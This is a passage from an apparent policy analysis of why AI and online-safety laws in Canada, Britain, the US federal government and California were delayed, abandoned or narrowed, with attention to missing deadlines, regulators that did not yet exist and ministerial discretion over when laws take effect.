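AIDA's lack of content added to the delay. The committee received the full amendments seven months after the House had sent it the bill, and witnesses who gave evidence before then were commenting on text that the government intended to replace. Listing the high-impact uses in the bill from the beginning would have avoided some of this disruption. But the committee had the new text for more than thirteen months before prorogation, and a slow committee, an overloaded bill and Trudeau's departure explain those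 months better than the original drafting does.

In June 2026 the new government revived privacy reform and online safety in separate bills, but it did not revive AIDA. The law firm Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long awaited federal privacy reform legislation* notes that the new privacy bill has no AI part. The bill also drops the tribunal. Since all three proposals had died together, the choice to revive only two suggests that AIDA itself, or AI regulation in general, had lost support.

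AIDA's reputation as a shell may have contributed to the government's decision not to revive it, since a minister would have had to start the drafting almost from the beginning and then defend the bill against the same critics. But the government's priorities had also changed. Carney appointed Evan Solomon as minister for AI and digital innovation, and Carney's government might have declined to revive even a well-drafted AI Act.

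### The strategy and bills of June 2026

At the end of the spring sitting, the government published an AI strategy and introduced the online-safety and privacy bills over two weeks (Karadeglija 2026, *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*). In the strategy, *AI for All*, the government indicated that it would deal with the risks of AI through targeted laws instead of a standalone AI Act (DLA Piper, *Canada tables Bill C-36*). Lawyers interviewed by Canadian Lawyer concluded that the government was unlikely to replace the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act under the strategy (*Artificial Intelligence and Data Act replacement unlikely under new national AI strategy*).

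*Bill C-34*, introduced in the House of Commons of Canada on 10 June 2026, is the closest thing to a successor to AIDA. It would regulate social media, AI chatbots and some other online services under a new Digital Safety Commission of Canada. It covers much less AI than AIDA did. A system counts as a chatbot service only if, among other things, the public can use it over the internet and it can simulate a sustained human-like relationship, such as a friendship or therapy. The bill would therefore not cover the loan-scoring system.

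For the chatbots it does cover, C-34 is far more definite than AIDA. If a user expresses an intention to commit suicide, for example, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where a human being is available. Its operator must also take adequate measures against:

- posing as a human being;
- posing as a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional and giving advice on that basis;
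- manipulating users into an emotional attachment that may cut them off from other people; and
- encouraging self-harm or violence.

All of this is in the bill's text, and the new Commission could add further measures by regulation.

Yet none of it would bind any company on the day the law came into force. The duties apply to a "regulated chatbot service", which must have at least the "significant number of users" that the cabinet sets by regulation. The cabinet could also designate a smaller service that poses a significant risk, but the bill defines "smaller" by the same number, so no chatbot is regulated until the cabinet sets it. Other parts of the bill need more steps, as the table below shows.

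| Part of C-34 | What the text requires | What is needed before it binds anyone, apart from commencement |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot safety | The duties described above | A regulation setting the number of users |
| Removal of child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent | Social media services must normally block the content within 24 hours | A regulation setting the number of users |
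| Minimum age of 16 | Social media services must use adequate age checks to keep younger children from having accounts | A regulation setting the number of users, and another naming the services or classes of service |
| Design features for children | Services must build in the features that regulations describe | A regulation setting the number of users, and one from the Commission describing the features |
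| Other online services that endanger children | They must protect children and publish safety plans | An analysis and recommendation by the Commission, a regulation creating a category of services, and one setting the number of users |

The rule on removing content sets a period of 24 hours unless the cabinet chooses a different one, so the duty is definite even if the cabinet does nothing. C-34 could have treated the size of a regulated service in the same way, with a number in the text that the cabinet could raise or lower. Large chatbots would then have had duties from the day the Act took effect.

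Law professor Michael Geist wrote in *Everything at Once* that C-34 leaves nearly every key component to regulations that do not yet exist, including which services face the age limit, how age is checked, which AI systems are covered and what standards apply to exemptions. He is right about each of these, but for chatbots his description applies much more to who must comply than to what they must do. AIDA needed regulations for both, whereas under C-34 one short regulation setting a number would activate most of the chatbot duties.

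As Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* advised the law firm's clients, nobody will know the precise scope of the Act until the government circulates draft regulations. In The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026), Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the advocacy group AI Governance and Safety Canada, called the bill an important first step but said its effectiveness depended on how the details were worked out.

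The second bill, the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-36* (2026), followed on 15 June. It would replace the federal privacy law for businesses. It is not a framework law in the same sense, because no regulation has to name the organisations it covers before it applies to them. With some exceptions, it would apply to "every organization" that handles personal information in the course of commercial activities. Each would have to put someone in charge of privacy, run a privacy programme and use information only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. The bill also treats what a company infers about someone as personal information, so it would cover many of the predictions that AI systems make about customers.

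C-36 would restrict surveillance pricing, in which a business uses personal data to charge particular customers more, but The Next Web's *Canada wants to stop companies from using your data* noted that the details were still missing.

### No deadlines, and a regulator still to build

C-34 has the same basic weakness as AIDA. It allows the Commission to make regulations under 31 headings and the cabinet to make others, including on the number of users, but the sections that grant these powers don't require either to use them and set no deadline. The Commission must issue guidelines on when a company should warn the police that a user may be about to kill or seriously injure someone, also with no deadline. The cabinet would decide when each provision comes into force.

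The bill requires the minister to start a review of the Act within three years of the review section coming into force, and to report to Parliament within a year of completing it. A separate review of the minimum age has the same deadlines. These reviews could embarrass a government that had made no regulations, but the cabinet decides when the three years begin, and the bill sets no limit on how long a review may last.

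Much of the work would fall to the Commission, which does not yet exist. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, the cabinet must designate a minister, appoint members, choose a chairperson and establish a head office before the Commission can come into being. The Commission must then publish each draft regulation for comment, and for some of them it must also consult the Privacy Commissioner. Until the Commission has a chairperson and two other members, the chairperson alone may use all its powers, so the government could get the work started sooner with a single appointment. Unpublished's *Carney government hands new privacy provisions to yet-to-be-established digital regulator* (2026) reported that officials still expected the Commission to need more than 18 months to become fully operational, although the government could bring some provisions into force earlier.

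The privacy bill, C-36, depends on the same regulator. It would rename the regulator the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission of Canada and have it enforce privacy law against businesses, which the independent Privacy Commissioner does now. The government has separated the subjects it bundled in 2022, but C-36 amends the Act that C-34 would create. If C-34 failed, the privacy bill's enforcement provisions would need redrafting.

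OpenMedia's *Fix Bill C-36* (2026) revives an old objection to AIDA by complaining that the Commission would answer to the AI minister, who is also responsible for attracting investment in AI. But the Commission would have more protection than AIDA's commissioner, who would have been an official in the minister's department. Under C-34, the Commission's members would serve fixed terms, and the cabinet could remove them only for cause.

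C-36 may take the longest to come into force. Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026), which draws on an estimate by Geist, reported that the bill was not expected to take effect until about 2030. A delay would do less harm than with AIDA or C-34, because the present privacy law would stay in force until C-36 replaced it. No earlier federal Act of this kind covers chatbots.

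In late August 2026, the Parliament of Canada's web pages listed both C-34, the *Safe Social Media Act*, and C-36, the privacy bill, at second reading in the House of Commons. The House had risen on 19 June without starting the second-reading debate on C-36, and it was not due back until 21 September. After second reading, a bill still has to go through a committee, a final vote in the House and the full Senate process, and Bill C-27 got only as far as committee.

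## Britain's 2017 age-verification law, passed and never brought into force

Unlike Canada's AI bill, which never reached a final vote, Britain's age-verification law was passed by Parliament, but ministers declined to bring it into force. Part 3 of the Digital Economy Act 2017, which required pornography websites to check their visitors' ages, received royal assent on 27 April 2017. By October 2019 it had a regulator, regulations and guidance that both Houses of Parliament had approved, and it needed little more than an order bringing its main duty into force. That month the government announced it would not make the order. Part 3 did not concern AI, but it is the clearest example in technology law of ministers abandoning a statute Parliament had passed.

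### What the Act required

Section 14 of the *Digital Economy Act 2017* required anyone who offered pornography to people in the United Kingdom "on a commercial basis" to ensure that under-18s could not normally see it. The Act defined pornography using Britain's existing film classification categories. The regulator could fine a site up to £250,000 or 5% of its turnover, whichever was greater. It could also notify the site's payment companies and advertisers, and order internet providers to block the site.

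Part 3 therefore had far more content than Ontario's AI sections or Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. It still needed four further steps:

1. The Secretary of State, the minister in charge, had to designate a regulator, with the approval of both Houses.
2. The regulator had to write guidance on which age checks it would accept, and both Houses had to approve the first version.
3. The Secretary of State had to settle by regulations which sites counted as commercial, again with both Houses' approval the first time.
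4. The Secretary of State had to bring the duty and the penalties into force.

The Act set no deadline for any of them. In July 2017 *The Digital Economy Act 2017 (Commencement No. 1) Regulations 2017* (2017) brought into force only the powers needed for the first three steps. The Act also required a report on how well Part 3 was working, but only 12 to 18 months after Part 3 came into force, so the report never became due.

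### Two years of postponements

The government designated the British Board of Film Classification (BBFC), which gives films their age ratings, as the regulator on 21 February 2018, according to the BBFC's *Consultation on draft Guidance on Age-verification Arrangements* (2018). That was only weeks before the first start date, one of several that the government missed.

- In July 2017 the government expected age checks to be in place by April 2018, as it announced in *A better deal for consumers in the digital age* (2017).
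- In March 2018 it put the start off until later that year, saying that it needed time "to make sure we get it right". The BBFC had not yet explained how the checks would work, and one developer told the broadcaster, in the BBC's *Online porn age checks delayed in UK* (2018), that companies were "working a little bit in the dark".
- Later in 2018 the digital minister, Margot James, told a Commons committee that the rules would be in force by April 2019. The Christian Institute's *Porn age checks delayed until April* (2018) quotes her as saying that the work had taken longer than she would have liked, but that she was confident of having got it right.
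- At the end of March 2019 the department would say only that it would announce a date "shortly", as the charity CARE reported in *Online porn age-verification scheme still not ready* (2019). In April it chose 15 July, which gave websites time to comply, and published the date in *Age-verification for online pornography to begin in July* (2019).
- On 20 June 2019 the Secretary of State, Jeremy Wright, told the Commons that the July date was off because his department had failed to notify the European Commission.

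The first delays occurred because the necessary work could not be done in the few weeks between the BBFC's designation and April 2018. The BBFC consulted on its guidance in March and April that year, the government laid it before Parliament in October, and the two Houses approved it in December.

The June 2019 delay resulted from an avoidable mistake. An EU directive required Britain, then still a member, to notify the Commission of new technical rules before adopting them, and the department had not done this for the age-check guidance. Wright explained to Parliament why correcting the mistake would take about six months (Hansard, 2019). The directive imposed a three-month standstill, which the Commission could extend by a month, and the guidance then had to go before Parliament again for roughly 40 days. He called his statement "an apology for delay, not a change of policy". John Whittingdale,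 a former Secretary of State, pointed out that the department had made the same kind of mistake before.

### The decision not to commence

Four months later, on 16 October 2019, Nicky Morgan, who had replaced Wright when Boris Johnson became prime minister, announced that the government "will not be commencing Part 3". PoliticsHome's *Ministers shelve controversial 'porn block' plans after series of delays* quotes her as saying that the government could protect children more coherently through its wider plans on online harms. It had set out those plans in a White Paper that April, proposing a general duty of care for online companies. Lord Morrow, a Democratic Unionist peer, later told the House of Lords that Morgan's announcement came two weeks after the EU notification period had ended. If so, the last obstacle the government had publicly identified was already gone.

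A junior minister, Matt Warman, defended the decision in the Commons the next day, arguing that Part 3 did not cover social media and that a new law would let Parliament revisit the definition of pornography (Hansard, *Online Pornography*, 2019). James, by then out of the government, replied that the children's charities, the age-check companies, the regulator and the pornography industry had all been ready. The BBFC (2019) also said it had "all systems in place". Warman said about £2.2 million of public money had been spent.

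Ministers had helped to create the gap on social media. The Act let them decide by regulation what counted as commercial, and James recalled that their regulations had exempted Twitter and other platforms. They had also agreed to review the rules after a year. Damian Collins, a Conservative MP, saw no reason why they could not bring Part 3 into force and add the wider law later. Warman answered that Part 3 would soon have needed fundamental reform.

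The change of ministers and the new ministers' prospect of a larger law of their own seem to explain the decision better than doubts about whether the scheme would work. Labour's Tom Watson called it unworkable, privacy campaigners feared leaks of viewing habits, and Wright had conceded in June that new encryption in web browsers would make it harder for internet providers to block sites. But any later law on age checks would face the same problems, and Warman did not rely on them. Because there was no statutory deadline, the new ministers could drop the scheme without asking Parliament.

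### Attempts to force the government's hand

AgeChecked, VeriMe, AVYourself and AVSecure, four companies that had built age-check software, went to court in 2020. EachOther's *Porn block tech companies in legal bid* reported that they were believed to be seeking about £3 million for their losses. They argued that ministers could decide when the scheme started but could not scrap it, much as the unions had argued in the 1995 House of Lords case on criminal injuries. On 16 July 2020, a High Court judge allowed them to challenge the decision as an abuse of power, according to 5 Essex Chambers' *Alan Payne QC and Aaron Moss act for Claimants* (2020).

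The case ended when the government promised to ask Parliament to repeal Part 3, as the companies' trade body, the Age Verification Providers Association, reported in *UK government faces further legal action on age checks for online pornography* (2021). This respected Parliament's authority over its own statute, but it gave the companies no age checks to sell. A father of four, Ioannis Dekas, and a student, Ava Vakil, brought a second case in 2021, also arguing that human rights law obliged the government to protect children from the harm. They too won permission to proceed, a decision that CARE welcomed in *Legal challenge alleging govt failed kids by refusing to enforce porn safeguards* (2021), but neither case brought Part 3 into force.

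Lord Morrow introduced a one-clause bill that would have required ministers to bring Part 3 into force by 20 June 2022. The government opposed it in the Lords debate in January 2022 (Hansard, *Digital Economy Act 2017 (Commencement of Part 3) Bill*, 2021). Its spokesman, Lord Sharpe, said that starting Part 3 would take at least "just under two years", because a new regulator would have to consult on new guidance. He added that the replacement law would probably have received royal assent by then, so the benefits of an interim scheme would be "minimal at best".

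He was right about when the new law would receive assent, 21 months later, but its age checks did not apply across all platforms until July 2025. By his own estimate, Part 3 could have protected children for about a year and a half by then. Part 3's supporters thought it could start much sooner. Baroness Benjamin said ministers could have reappointed the BBFC within 40 days, and the trade body called Part 3 "oven-ready", though its members stood to profit from an early start.

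### The Online Safety Act

The replacement, the Online Safety Act 2023, received royal assent on 26 October 2023 and repealed Part 3 of the *Digital Economy Act 2017* the same day. The official text of the 2017 Act now has rows of dots in place of those sections, and several enforcement sections still carry the label "prospective", meaning they never came into force.

The government had said it was dropping Part 3 in favour of a more comprehensive law. Its first draft of that law, in 2021, covered services where users share or search for content, which left out many commercial pornography sites. The Secretary of State at the time admitted to a parliamentary committee that there was "a gap", and the final Act closed it.

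The Act made Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, responsible for enforcement. It gave Ofcom 18 months from assent to submit its main codes of practice, which describe how companies can meet their duties, although Ofcom could extend the period. Ofcom published the children's codes in April 2025, just as the 18 months were ending. Sites that publish their own pornography had been required to check ages since that January. TechRadar's *Case dismissed* (2025) reported that from 25 July 2025 all platforms showing adult or potentially harmful material had to check ages before giving access to it.

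Inforrm's *Law and Media Round Up* (2026) reported in March that Ofcom had used its powers to fine the message board 4chan a total of £520,000 for several failures, including the lack of age checks to keep children from pornography.

Eight years and three months passed between the first royal assent and the start of the July 2025 duties. A child who was ten when Parliament passed Part 3 was an adult by the time those duties began. The government spent about two and a half years preparing Part 3, and its replacement became law four years after that. The replacement then took only 21 months to put into effect.

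### Why the second law took effect

| | Part 3 of the 2017 Act | Online Safety Act 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Commercial pornography sites | Pornography sites, social media, search engines and others |
| Regulator | Chosen by the minister after the Act passed | Ofcom, named in the Act |
| Detailed rules | Guidance, with no deadline | Codes of practice, with main drafts due in 18 months |
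| Maximum fine | £250,000 or 5% of turnover | £18 million or 10% of revenue |
| Blocking a site | The regulator could order it | Ofcom must normally ask a court |
| Start of the main duties | When the minister chose | Mostly when the minister chose |

Ministers' control over starting dates does not explain the difference, because they kept control of most of those dates under both laws, as the last row shows. Higher fines do not explain it either, since no fine applies before it is in force. The second law was also no more complete on paper. Lord Morrow complained in 2022 that its draft left future codes to settle which businesses would need age checks, whereas Part 3 had a definite duty in its text.

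The choice of regulator probably mattered. Ofcom already existed, and by January 2022, almost two years before the Act passed, it had funding for the new work and was recruiting staff. The BBFC was not designated until ten months after assent. That wait explains some of the early delay to Part 3, but not its abandonment, because the BBFC was ready by October 2019.

The deadline for the codes put pressure on Ofcom to finish the detailed rules, and Britain's departure from the EU had removed the notification step that had made Part 3 miss its last start date. The Act's wider scope may have mattered most, because ministers could no longer argue, as they had when they dropped Part 3 in 2019, that a bigger law was on the way. No comparable replacement was in preparation after 2023, and the Act survived a change of governing party in 2024. With only two laws to compare, nobody can confidently separate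 these causes.

Parts of the Act have also been slow to take effect. Its heaviest duties apply only to large "Category 1" services, and SCL's *High Court dismisses Wikimedia's claim judicial review case* (2025) notes that the Secretary of State "must" make regulations setting the thresholds. The foundation behind Wikipedia challenged the regulations the minister made. In *Wikimedia Foundation v Secretary of State for Science Innovation and Technology* (2025), the High Court judge observed that the case was delaying a process that had to finish before important parts of the Act could take effect. The court dismissed the claim in August 2025, 22 months after the Act received royal assent.

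### What carries over to AI laws

Part 3 shows that putting more duties in the statute, as critics of framework laws on AI usually ask, is not enough if a minister decides when those duties begin. Canada's AI bill, even as amended, would have let the cabinet decide when its duties began.

The argument that ended Part 3 is also easy to make about AI. A law drafted for one generation of AI systems will always seem to leave out the next, so a minister who doesn't want to bring the law into force can promise a broader one. Even a sincere promise, as Britain's was, can still delay regulation by years.

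Other features of the case apply less well to AI laws. Britain could borrow its definition from its film classification system, and companies already had working age-check products. According to the Earl of Erroll, the largest pornography firms would accept age checks if their smaller rivals had to use them too. AI regulators often have to invent their categories and tests, so a long wait for AI rules is weaker evidence that a government has lost interest.

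Parliament has since passed a related Act, in 2026, which requires age-based restrictions on social media to be in place by July 2027, according to *Growing Up in the Online World* (2026), a consultation response from FIPR, a British think tank on information policy. The deadline gives ministers less freedom over timing than they had in 2017. But FIPR objects that the Act also gives the Secretary of State "sweeping powers" without parliamentary scrutiny, so ministers have a great deal of freedom over the content of the restrictions.

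## American AI and privacy laws whose deadlines agencies missed

Britain's deadline for age limits on social media has yet to arrive, but agencies have already missed deadlines in two American laws from late 2020. In November 2020, Californians voted for a privacy law that required regulations by 1 July 2022, including rules on automated decisions. In December, Congress passed the AI in Government Act, which gave federal officials between four and eighteen months to produce guidance and workforce studies on the government's own use of AI. Both laws used the word "shall", but neither set an automatic consequence for missing a deadline. The federal guidance came two and a half years late, and California's rules on automated decisions came more than three years late.

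### The AI in Government Act

The U.S. Congress passed the *AI in Government Act of 2020* as a few pages of a much larger spending law. The Act gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, 270 days to send agencies a memorandum on acquiring and using AI. The memorandum had to help agencies decide which officials were responsible for AI, recommend ways to remove barriers to its use while protecting civil liberties, and identify good practice in reducing discriminatory bias. OMB also had to supply a template for agencies' plans for following the memorandum. Beyond listing these subjects, the Act left nearly all of the guidance's content to OMB.

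The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring rules for the federal civil service, had to identify the skills that AI work requires. It had to create or update an "occupational series", the official job category agencies use to advertise and grade a post. It also had to estimate how many AI staff each agency had and how many each would need in two and five years.

| Task | Due | What happened |
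|---|---|---|
| OPM sends Congress a plan for its tasks | April 2021 | Not done by November 2022 |
| OMB publishes draft guidance for comment | June 2021 | Published in November 2023 |
| OMB issues final guidance | September 2021 | Issued in March 2024, without the template |
| Each agency publishes a plan | 180 days after the guidance | Some appeared in 2024; most agencies published new ones in September and October 2025 |
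| OPM identifies key skills | June 2022 | OPM issued a list in 2023 and was still checking it in February 2024 |
| OPM estimates and forecasts AI staff | June 2022 | Done by May 2024 |
| OPM creates or updates a job category | June 2022 | Not done by May 2024; OPM later reported it complete |

The fourth row shows a weakness in how Congress wrote the deadlines. An agency's 180 days to produce its plan began only when OMB issued its memorandum, so OMB's delay postponed every agency's deadline.

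The Act's one automatic provision was a sunset clause for the AI Center of Excellence, which was meant to help other agencies adopt the technology. The General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, had set up the center as Congress required. The section creating it was to expire after five years, on 27 December 2025. The Act set no automatic consequence for the tasks that OMB and OPM had not done.

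### What researchers could verify in 2022

Three Stanford researchers published the first systematic check on the Act in December 2022 and described their method in a later conference paper, Lawrence, Cui and Ho's *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023). They went line by line through the Act and two executive orders, which are binding instructions from the president to federal agencies, and listed each action that an official had to take. One order, from 2019, promoted American leadership in AI, and the other, from December 2020, set principles for trustworthy AI in government. The final list had 45 requirements, excluding one that was not yet due.

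In October and November 2022, researchers searched agency websites, the government's AI site and the wider web for public evidence that officials had carried out each requirement. Where a requirement was ambiguous, they gave the agency the benefit of the doubt. They verified that officials had implemented about 27% of the requirements and found that officials had missed the deadline for another 16%. They could not tell whether officials had implemented the remaining 58%.

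Later writers often repeat the paper's headline finding that "fewer than 40 percent" of the requirements could be verified. Agencies may have done some of the remaining work without publishing it, so the other 60-plus percent is not a failure rate. Officials had met none of the AI in Government Act's four requirements with deadlines. This result is much firmer, because most of the four called for documents that would have been easy to find.

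Lawrence and colleagues also examined two duties under the executive orders. Regulatory agencies had to publish plans for regulating AI, but only five of the 41 that seemed to be covered had done so. The Department of Energy's plan had "None" in every section, while the health department's identified 11 statutes that gave it some authority over AI. Most agencies also had to publish an inventory of their own AI systems. Of 220 agencies and sub-agencies, 76% had not published one. Many of these may have had no AI to list, but nearly half of the agencies known to use machine learning had not published an inventory.

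The researchers blamed a lack of expertise, staff and committed leadership, along with vague instructions. For example, the 2019 order left a White House committee to determine which agencies had to write regulatory plans. The researchers asked a committee member which agencies these were and received no answer.

These figures describe the end of 2022, and some of the missing work has since appeared. But the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress and can question officials directly, found much the same a year later. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reported that OMB had still not issued its guidance or OPM created its job category. Of 23 large civilian agencies, ten had carried out all the AI requirements specific to them, twelve had carried out some, and one was exempt. GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies.

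### How executive orders overtook the Act

OMB issued its final guidance in a memorandum on 28 March 2024, thirty months after the statutory deadline. It was responding to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and which gave OMB 150 days to tell agencies how to manage AI. OMB published a draft two days after the order was signed and met the order's deadline on the last day.

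The order does not fully explain the draft, since the White House had already announced in May 2023 that one would appear that summer. But agencies also acted quickly on the rest of the order. In 2024 GAO examined 13 of its requirements on AI management and hiring that were due by the end of March, and found that agencies had acted on all of them. GAO had chosen requirements with clear deliverables, which are easier to meet than vague ones. But the AI in Government Act also had clear deliverables, and largely the same offices had delayed them for years.

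An executive order has the president's attention at first, but the next president can revoke it. President Trump revoked Order 14110 in January 2025, and in April OMB replaced the 2024 memorandum with one intended to speed up the government's use of AI. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) compares the two memoranda. Both require agencies to test high-risk systems before using them, assess their impact and train the people who oversee them. The 2024 memorandum also required a plain-language public notice and, for systems that affected people's rights, a way to opt out. The 2025 memorandum only encourages agencies to consult the public, replaces the opt-out with appeals for people harmed by a decision, and exempts small pilot projects from the full requirements.

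The AI in Government Act allowed both versions. Congress required the guidance to identify good practice on bias, for instance, but did not require agencies to follow any particular practice. It also told OMB to update the memorandum every two years for a decade, which gives each administration a chance to rewrite it.

The change also made agencies start their plans again. *Federal AI Leadership and Compliance* (2025), the Stanford HAI researchers' follow-up study, drew on anonymous interviews with the officials in charge of AI at their agencies. FedScoop reported that the study found few agencies had disclosed their plans for complying with the 2024 memorandum, and that agencies had not asked for enough money for their AI work. The memorandum became obsolete three months after the study appeared.

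GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counted 94 current government-wide AI requirements, drawn from statutes, executive orders and OMB guidance. By July 2025, agencies had implemented four of the 35 recommendations GAO made in 2023, but not those on the missing template and the unfinished job category.

OPM has since acted on the job category. In 2024 it issued *The Artificial Intelligence Classification Policy and Talent Acquisition Guidance* for agencies to use while it continued studying AI jobs. OPM's *Appendix* on its responses to auditors later reported that the agency had completed the job category, the estimate and the forecasts and was reporting this to GAO, but did not explain which job category it meant. In April 2026, OPM director Kupor's *Issuance of the Competency Based Position Classification Standard* updated the category for information technology jobs and mentioned AI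 among the technologies changing the work. It cited several other laws and orders as reasons for the update, but not the AI in Government Act.

GAO's work in 2026 points to gaps in how agencies carry out AI rules. In March, it called on OMB to address privacy in its AI guidance (Collins, 2026, *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance*). In April, it found that agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases, although the White House had told them to in its guidance and their use of AI had more than doubled between 2023 and 2024 (Lyskawa, 2026, *GAO Says Agencies Should Reflect On AI Procurements*).

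The newest findings concern the Defense Department, which GAO had left out of its 2023 review. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* report of 14 October 2026 found that the office in charge of the department's own rules on responsible AI lacked staff and had not settled who was responsible for what. The office had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). GAO suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations that were still open. Agencies missed deadlines under the AI in Government Act, so an order from Congress may not be enough.

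### California's deadline and the rules that missed it

California's law placed duties on private companies, so a late rule there affected parties with the means to sue. Voters approved Proposition 24, the California Privacy Rights Act, in November 2020. It strengthened the state's existing privacy statute and created the California Privacy Protection Agency to write and enforce regulations. The agency had to adopt final regulations by 1 July 2022, and enforcement of the new provisions would begin on 1 July 2023.

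The agency was still being set up for much of the time it had to write the regulations. State leaders appointed its five-member board in March 2021, and the board hired its first executive director that October. The agency opened its first formal rule-making in July 2022, a week after the deadline for finishing. It completed those regulations on 29 March 2023, almost nine months late, and they covered only 12 of the 15 required subjects, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's client alert *California Appeals Court Moves Up Enforcement Date for Latest CCPA Regulations* (2024). The other three were cyber security audits, risk assessments and automated decision-making.

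### The lawsuit over late rules

The California Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses in the state, sued the agency the next day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Says California Privacy Agency Can Enforce Rules* (2024). The two dates in the law were a year apart, so businesses would have had twelve months to study the regulations and change their systems if the agency had finished on time. Because it finished late, they had three months. The Chamber argued that voters had intended businesses to have the full year, so enforcement should start later too.

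On 30 June 2023, the day before enforcement was due to begin, a judge in Sacramento agreed and ordered the agency to wait one year after each regulation took effect before enforcing it. CalChamber's *Sac Court* (2023) welcomed the ruling and repeated the Chamber's argument that it would be unfair to enforce a law when businesses "don't even know what the rules are yet".

This argument has some force, because a company that has to redesign its website and retrain its staff needs to know what the regulations require, and the agency's delay was not the company's fault. But the order went beyond restoring the time lost on the first regulations. It would have delayed enforcement of every late regulation by a year, including those the agency had not yet drafted. The Chamber had also complained about the missing subjects, but the judge declined to set a deadline for the agency to finish them. The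 public still lacked three sets of regulations and would now have to wait longer to benefit from the other twelve.

The agency appealed, and on 9 February 2024 the California Court of Appeal reversed the order in *California Privacy Protection Agency v. The Superior Court of Sacramento County*. The judges acknowledged that the agency had missed its deadline. But in a passage quoted in Inside Privacy's *California Appeals Court Vacates Enforcement Delay of CPPA Regulations*, they found no "explicit and forceful language" in the law that prohibited enforcement until a year after final regulations. The voters had chosen a calendar date for enforcement to begin, although they could have set it at twelve months after the agency finished.

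The Chamber lost the case, but businesses still gained seven months during which a court order kept the agency from enforcing regulations that were already final. The first order would have delayed enforcement until 29 March 2024, according to *California Appeals Court Allows Immediate Enforcement of CPRA Regulations*, by the law firm Wiley, so the agency won back only the last seven weeks.

The appeal mattered more for regulations the agency had not yet issued. Farella Braun + Martel's *Court Reinstates CPPA Enforcement Authority* advised clients that the agency could enforce these with no waiting period. Foley's *California state appeals court restores California Privacy Protection Agency's power* warned that businesses might have much less than a year to comply with the rules on automated decisions. The agency ultimately chose to give them more than a year.

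The litigation shows that a regulated industry can use a missed deadline to argue for more time. Legislatures usually set deadlines to make regulators act sooner, but here a business group used one to delay enforcement for seven months. Drafters can prevent such disputes by stating whether enforcement starts later if the regulations are late. A fixed start date may leave businesses little time to prepare, while a date that moves gives anyone who dislikes the regulations a reason to welcome delay.

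### How the automated-decision rules shrank

The 2020 law required regulations that would let people find out how a business used automated decision-making about them and, in some circumstances, opt out of it. The agency completed the regulations almost five years after the vote.

- In November 2023 it published a first draft, which the board sent back for more work the following month.
- In March 2024 the board voted three to two to prepare the draft for formal rule-making.
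- In November 2024 it voted four to one to begin the formal process, and it took comments from the public until February 2025.
- In May 2025 it published a much narrower version for further comment.
- In July 2025 the board adopted the regulations unanimously.
- In September 2025 the state's Office of Administrative Law, which reviews regulations before they take effect, approved them.

The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses that were already using automated systems for important decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on those systems, four and a half years after the deadline voters set for finishing the regulations. Under the same package, the largest companies must complete their first cyber security audit reports by April 2028, and the smallest by April 2030.

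Much of the original plan had gone by then.

| | Draft of November 2024 | Final regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the technology | Makes the decision, or is a key factor in a person's decision | Replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making |
| Decisions covered | Jobs, housing, education, lending, health care, insurance, criminal justice and essential goods | Jobs, housing, education, lending and health care |
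| Profiling people at work, in education or in public places | Covered | Not covered |
| Advertising based on a person's behaviour | Covered | Not covered |
| Using personal information to train certain AI systems | Covered | Not covered |

The first row probably matters most. Suppose an employer uses software to score job applicants, and a recruiter reads the scores and decides whom to interview. Under the 2024 draft, the employer would have had to tell applicants about the software if the scores were a key factor in the decision. Under the final version, it doesn't have to if the recruiter understands the scores, considers other relevant information and has the authority to depart from them. Another part of the package still requires a risk assessment for some of the profiling and training that the board removed here, but that assessment doesn't give applicants notice or a way to opt out.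 The agency estimated that about 90% of the businesses covered by the earlier version would no longer have to comply.

The agency came under pressure to narrow the rules. The Chamber and other business groups objected to the cost. A group of state legislators complained that the agency was straying from privacy into the general regulation of AI, which they considered their own job. In April 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom warned the agency in a letter that the rules could harm California's technology industry. Unions and privacy groups urged the board to keep the broader version, but it did not.

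The board made its largest cuts after months of organised opposition, and they closely matched what the opponents had asked for. But lobbying may not fully explain the cuts. The board had begun discussing a narrower text at a meeting earlier that April, before the governor's letter. Alastair Mactaggart, who had led the campaign for Proposition 24, cast the only vote against the November 2024 draft because he thought it went too far. He was not an ally of the Chamber, which had named him among the defendants in *California Chamber of Commerce v. California Privacy Protection Agency* (2023).

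By then the agency also faced a second deadline. Under California's general law on rule-making, an agency that does not complete a regulation within a year of giving formal notice has to start the process again. The board gave notice in November 2024 and finished with time to spare. It had missed the 2022 deadline by years, but missing this one would have meant losing the work it had already done. That risk may have encouraged members who disagreed about the rules to settle for a version they could all support.

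### Staffing, politics and lobbying compared

Staffing problems explain much of the delay in both California and Washington. California's agency could hardly have written regulations on 15 subjects within nine months of hiring its first director. OPM was supposed to measure the government's shortage of AI staff while federal agencies were struggling to recruit technical experts. Nextgov/FCW's *OPM pushes ahead on AI workforce policy, but key deliverables are overdue* (2024) reported that OPM was still working on tasks due in mid-2022. In comments republished by Stanford Law School, Daniel Ho, one of the Stanford researchers, saw these "puzzling delays" as a sign of structural problems in federal hiring. Smaller agencies have more difficulty. Langevin found that the agency supervising offenders in Washington, DC, was still working out its procedures for high-impact AI after publishing its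 plan.

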